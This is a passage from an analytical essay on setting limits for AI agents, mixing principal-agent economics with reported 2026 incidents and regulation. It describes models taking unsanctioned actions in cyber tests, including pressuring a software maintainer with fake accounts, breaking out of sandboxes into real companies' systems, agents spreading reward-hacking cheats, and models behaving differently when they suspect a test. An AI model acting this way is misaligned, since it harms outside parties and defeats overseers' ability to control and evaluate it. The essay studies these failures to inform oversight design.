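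In the ordering example, suppose the bias is 0.1 and a vetoed order is replaced by a standard order of 0.5. If the agent proposes 0.55, the owner infers that the right order is 0.45, which is closer to 0.5 than to 0.55, and vetoes the proposal. An agent that anticipates this will stop making honest proposals just above 0.5. In the usual solution of the model, it accepts the standard order when it would prefer anything from 0.5 to 0.7, and it exaggerates to 0.9 when it would prefer 0.7 to 0.9. The owner accepts 0.9 because, on average, it is no worse than 0.5. The expected loss with the veto is 0.0153, compared with 0.0087 for the cap and 0.0100 for no oversight.

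The result depends heavily on the fallback. If the fallback for a vetoed order is 0.9 instead of 0.5, the veto works exactly as well as the best cap. Tymofiy Mylovanov proved in 2008 that a principal can generally get the best available outcome from a veto by choosing the right fallback. An approval system therefore needs a well-chosen fallback as well as an attentive reviewer.

The model understates how well approval works because it gives the owner no information except the proposal. A real owner could recognise an order for 50 million dollars as absurd. But the model also assumes that the owner reads every proposal and reasons correctly about it, which few users of coding agents do, and this overstates the benefit of approval.

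### Some tasks and not others

The ordering agent makes one kind of decision, and its cap limits the only thing that matters. A general-purpose agent makes thousands of kinds of decision, and its aims may be closer to its overseer's in some than in others. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) concludes that it can be rational to delegate particular kinds of problem to a moderately misaligned agent if the agent is accurate enough or can do enough things the overseer can't. Delegating every kind of problem is rational only if the agent is almost perfectly aligned, even if the overseer can see exactly how it reasons.

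*Minimal Oversight* (2026) turns this into a limit on the share of each type of work an agent may handle, with a higher limit where the evidence for that type is stronger. The wholesale firm might let its agent handle 95% of bills from regular suppliers but only 5% of new contracts. But evidence about routine work is of little use for predicting how the agent would behave in a rare situation where it could do great damage.

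The economic models also assume that the agent can't exceed the cap, that the owner's estimate of its bias is honest, that there is only one agent, and that losses are limited. Events in 2026 cast doubt on all four assumptions for the most capable AI models.

### Harm inside the limit

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, AISI (2026) reports, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says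 no real-world harm resulted.

AISI had given the model internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. The model therefore didn't have to bypass any technical limits to contact outsiders, even though doing so was outside the task.

Such gaps are more dangerous when the agent is more capable, because it considers more plans. Suppose 1% of the plans that comply with a limit cause some harm the limit doesn't measure. An agent that considers ten plans has about a 10% chance of finding a harmful one. An agent that considers 1,000 will almost certainly find several, and if one of them is also the quickest way to finish the task, the agent may well choose it. Basak and Shapiro's investor likewise did not insure against the losses that a value-at-risk limit ignores.

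Overseers can limit what the agent can reach instead of listing the harms it must avoid. An agent that can contact only three approved addresses can't pressure a stranger, even if nobody foresaw that it might. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and redesigned its tests before resuming most of them around the start of October.

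This is a good reply for agents whose work needs little access. It is weaker for an agent that negotiates contracts or answers customers, because the access that makes such an agent useful also lets it do harm. Automatic reviewers don't solve this problem, because they leave much of what the agent does within its limits unchecked.

### Agents that can break the boundary

A limit on access is only as reliable as the mechanism that enforces it. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published by Anthropic, describes the incident and reports that Anthropic's own models had gained unauthorised access to the systems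 of three organisations.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth case. A wider search of about 481 million found nothing else as serious.

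OpenAI's models defeated an enforcement point, while in Anthropic's incidents, as at Knight Capital, the enforcement point was missing. A more capable model makes both failures worse because it is more likely to find an unknown flaw in an enforcement point and can do more when there isn't one.

AISI has since measured how good the latest models are at breaking into a network, using a simulated company network it built called Zero Energy. The network's design had passed a security review and nobody had planted a way in, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all 12 attempts without human help. The quickest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

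AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. So the test doesn't show that a user of the public version could break into a real company. The result is still worrying, because anyone who sets limits for capable agents has to consider what happens if the agent's own safeguards fail. Ordinary corporate security, if unmonitored, shouldn't count as a hard limit for a model like this.

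*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic tests whether an agent tries to cross a boundary. The model gets a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with something outside that would help it finish. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but misused what they found much less often than earlier models did. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2, the newest model, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

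That is a large improvement, and the rate in ordinary work should be far lower, because the 3.1% was measured in situations designed to be tempting. It is still too high to rely on by itself. Over 100 tempting situations, if they were independent, the chance of at least one misuse would be 96%.

The chance that an agent causes harm outside its boundary is roughly

chance that it tries × chance that it succeeds × chance that nobody stops it in time.

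Suppose an agent tries to escape its limits in 3% of tempting situations and succeeds in 1% of its attempts, so it escapes in 0.03% of those situations. If a later model tries just as rarely but succeeds half the time, it escapes in 1.5% of them, which is 50 times as often. Unless the people in charge also strengthen the boundary, the escape rate will fall only if alignment improves faster than hacking ability.

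Some remedies make the agent less willing to try to reach outside its sandbox. O’Rahilly and Kaviani described the sandbox's rules to the model, gave it a way to report weaknesses, and had auto mode check its actions. With these measures, models reached outside up to 96% less often, which would lower a rate of 30% to 1.2%. The measures take little effort and are clearly worthwhile, but explaining the rules works only if the model follows them. After its own incident, AISI took the position that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

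An agent could also get its limit changed instead of breaking it. It might persuade a manager to raise a budget, or edit the program that enforces the budget while doing legitimate maintenance, much as Citigroup's traders changed a setting without approval. Keeping limits out of an agent's control gets harder as companies use AI to write and supervise more of their software.

The enforcement points that look strongest against a capable agent withhold something it needs. An agent that has never received the password to the payments system can't simply be talked into using it, and to move money it must get through the bank's security as well as the firm's. However, the agent also can't make any payments without the bank. That is acceptable for payments, but a similar restriction would defeat the purpose of using an agent for many other tasks.

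### Tests that the model recognises

Suppose a company accepts a 0.1% chance of harm per task. By the rule of three, about 3,000 test tasks completed without harm would support the claim that the model stays within that limit, provided it behaves in tests as it does in use.

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. In AISI's tests of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In the worst case, a model would behave perfectly whenever it had that suspicion. Only 120 of the 3,000 tests would then be informative, and the true rate of harm could be as high as 2.5%, which is 25 times the rate the company accepted.

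The worst case probably overstates the problem, since a model can consider that something might be a test without acting on it. Anthropic has tried to measure whether models act on this awareness by examining their internal activity. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that investigators connected awareness of a test to a substantive choice the model made in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But as cheema points out, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much. Nobody can correct a tolerance for the effect without knowing its direction and size.

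A model's belief that it is being tested can make it behave better or worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated AISI's July incident in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. A model that mistakes reality for a test may therefore behave worse in use than its developers expect. But Mythos 5 also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its stated belief that nobody real was involved therefore can't fully explain its behaviour.

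Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even if the model appears to know that it is a simulation. That is sensible, because otherwise a developer could dismiss bad results from such tests. But the advice doesn't settle how much to trust good results, which a company needs to justify a looser limit.

A company could instead learn from the agent's real work, which isn't a test even if the agent suspects it is. It would start with tight limits and loosen them as the agent completes more work without causing harm, as robotaxi companies do. This helps with frequent, modest harms, but not with a model that behaves well until it has enough access to do something serious, because its earlier record would look the same as a safe model's. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists two related limitations of its assessment: models may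 be aware of tests more often than the company believes, and a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.

### A thousand copies of the same mistake

If a company runs 1,000 copies of one model, every copy has the same weaknesses, whereas 1,000 human clerks would each have different ones.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, and each has a 0.1% chance of a harmful act on any given day. The company can expect an average of one harmful act a day, whether or not the failures are related. If they are independent, the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%, and the chance of ten or more is about one in ten million. If a single fault affects every copy at once, there are no harmful acts on 999 days out of 1,000, and 1,000 on the remaining day. A risk budget based only on the chance of any harm would make the second case look far safer, at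 0.1% a day instead of 63%. The budget also needs to include the size of the harm, as expected shortfall does in trading.

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on agents cheating on tasks to pass automated checks, using six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

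Catching a cheat gave little protection, as 34% of agents that saw a cheat rejected by an AI reviewer still cheated. Cheating also carried over to new problems. Even with no teammates' work to copy, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

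Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, describes a similar case at Google DeepMind, where 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a flaw in the program that graded their work, and a way to exploit it spread in 27 minutes. Although the agents had instructions not to cheat, 14% did. About a quarter reported the cheating, so contact between agents can also help overseers.

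These were cheats on tests, and a shortcut spreads through a shared record more easily than something that takes skill or access. But the speed matters for any limit that relies on a person to respond. An alarm threshold that gets a person to respond within half an hour would have been too slow for DeepMind's agents.

A company can respond by setting limits for the whole fleet. It can cap the total that all copies may spend in an hour, start with only a few copies of each new version, and stop every copy when several fail in the same way. Vaid's results also suggest removing a rejected cheat from the shared record, since marking it as rejected isn't enough. Using different models for different jobs should make failures less alike, though perhaps less than hoped, since Järviniemi and colleagues found problems like those of Mythos 5 in models from other companies.

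Approving each action doesn't prevent shared failures. When hundreds of copies of an agent run into the same problem, they all ask for help at once, as Waymo's cars did in San Francisco.

### Harms too large to test for

In the ordering example with a bias of 0.1, the owner is 0.0747 better off with a capped agent than with no agent. If the agent also has a small chance of causing a disaster a million times as bad as the largest ordinary error (a loss of 1), delegating is worthwhile only if that chance is below 0.0747 in a million, or about one in 13 million orders. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 40 million orders without a disaster. Nobody could run that many realistic tests, and a failure in any of them would cause the disaster.

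AI companies handle such risks by setting thresholds on what a model can do. OpenAI counts a model as "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing Astra, the company announced that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached this level. A capability threshold is easier to test than a rate of harm, because a tester can give the model a hard target and see whether it gets in. The threshold serves as an alarm. When a model reaches it, the company must decide what protection is sufficient, which again requires estimating a rate of harm that can't be tested.

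Companies mostly publish their risk estimates in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in its cybersecurity tests. The company deserves credit for reporting a higher risk. But "low" has no agreed value, so outsiders can't tell whether the company has stayed within its risk tolerance, or whether its "low" is the same as a competitor's.

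A risk estimate might be worse than none if it is a guess presented as a measurement. It is better to rely less on the estimate by denying the agent some abilities entirely. If an agent can't send instructions to a power station, no one needs to test how often it would make mistakes in doing so. This cruder limit gives up the benefits of delegation in that area, which is reasonable when the possible loss is too large for those benefits to outweigh.

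### Who may accept a risk for other people

When the wholesale firm's owner decides to risk $100,000 a year on bad payments, the owner bears any losses. In AISI's incident, AISI decided how much access to give the model, but part of the risk fell on a software maintainer outside AISI who had not agreed to it.

The ordering example shows why it matters who sets the cap. Suppose the agent's bias is 0.1 relative to the company that runs it, and the company wants 0.2 more than is best for the public, perhaps because it earns money from every order. The best cap for the company's own purposes is then 1.1, which is higher than any order the public could want. With that cap, the public's expected loss is 0.0807, hardly better than the 0.0833 it would suffer if nobody used the agent's knowledge. A cap chosen for the public's benefit would be 0.7, with an expected loss of 0.0540.

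The European Union's AI Act deals with this in its rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets public benefits. An agent that pays invoices would normally fall outside these rules. Article 9 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The provider must also define metrics and probabilistic thresholds in advance and test the system against them.

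This amounts to a legal duty to set limits in advance and to take harm to other people into account. But the Act sets no figure for acceptable risk, so the provider judges what is acceptable, and regulators can challenge that judgement later.

Article 14 also requires the provider to design the system for human oversight, so that people can understand its limitations, notice when they are relying on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. Oversight should match the system's risks, autonomy and context, which allows the use of alarms and operating envelopes.

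It makes an exception for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This helps most when the reviewers' errors are independent. If each independently misses 10% of false matches, both miss only 1%. If the second reviewer defers to the first, or the same poor photograph misleads both, the pair may do little better than one. Even independent reviewers can miss most errors if each catches few alone. Two who each caught 13.6% of errors, the rate of the testers in Anthropic's coding experiment, would together catch about 25%.

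If EU or national lawmakers consider the two-person check disproportionate, they can waive it for police, migration, border and asylum work, where a false match can lead to someone losing their liberty.

Neither article binds the providers of high-risk systems yet. The Act originally applied them to most such systems from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone this to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Separate duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Under the accompanying voluntary code of practice, developers of the most capable models set their own criteria for acceptable systemic risk and must justify them.

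The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. The framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", which NIST defines as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. NIST expects tolerances to vary with the use and to reflect laws, industry norms and the views of communities. But if a system presents catastrophic risks, it recommends that development and deployment stop safely until people can manage those risks.

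NIST's definition suits the owner of the wholesale firm, who both accepts the risk and bears it. It doesn't fit a company whose agent could damage thousands of other people's computers, because they would bear most of the risk. The EU's approach is better here because it requires the provider to consider those people, but it still lets the provider weigh their safety against its own product. Britain's standard for self-driving vehicles goes further because Parliament set the minimum, and a manufacturer can't choose a lower one to save money.
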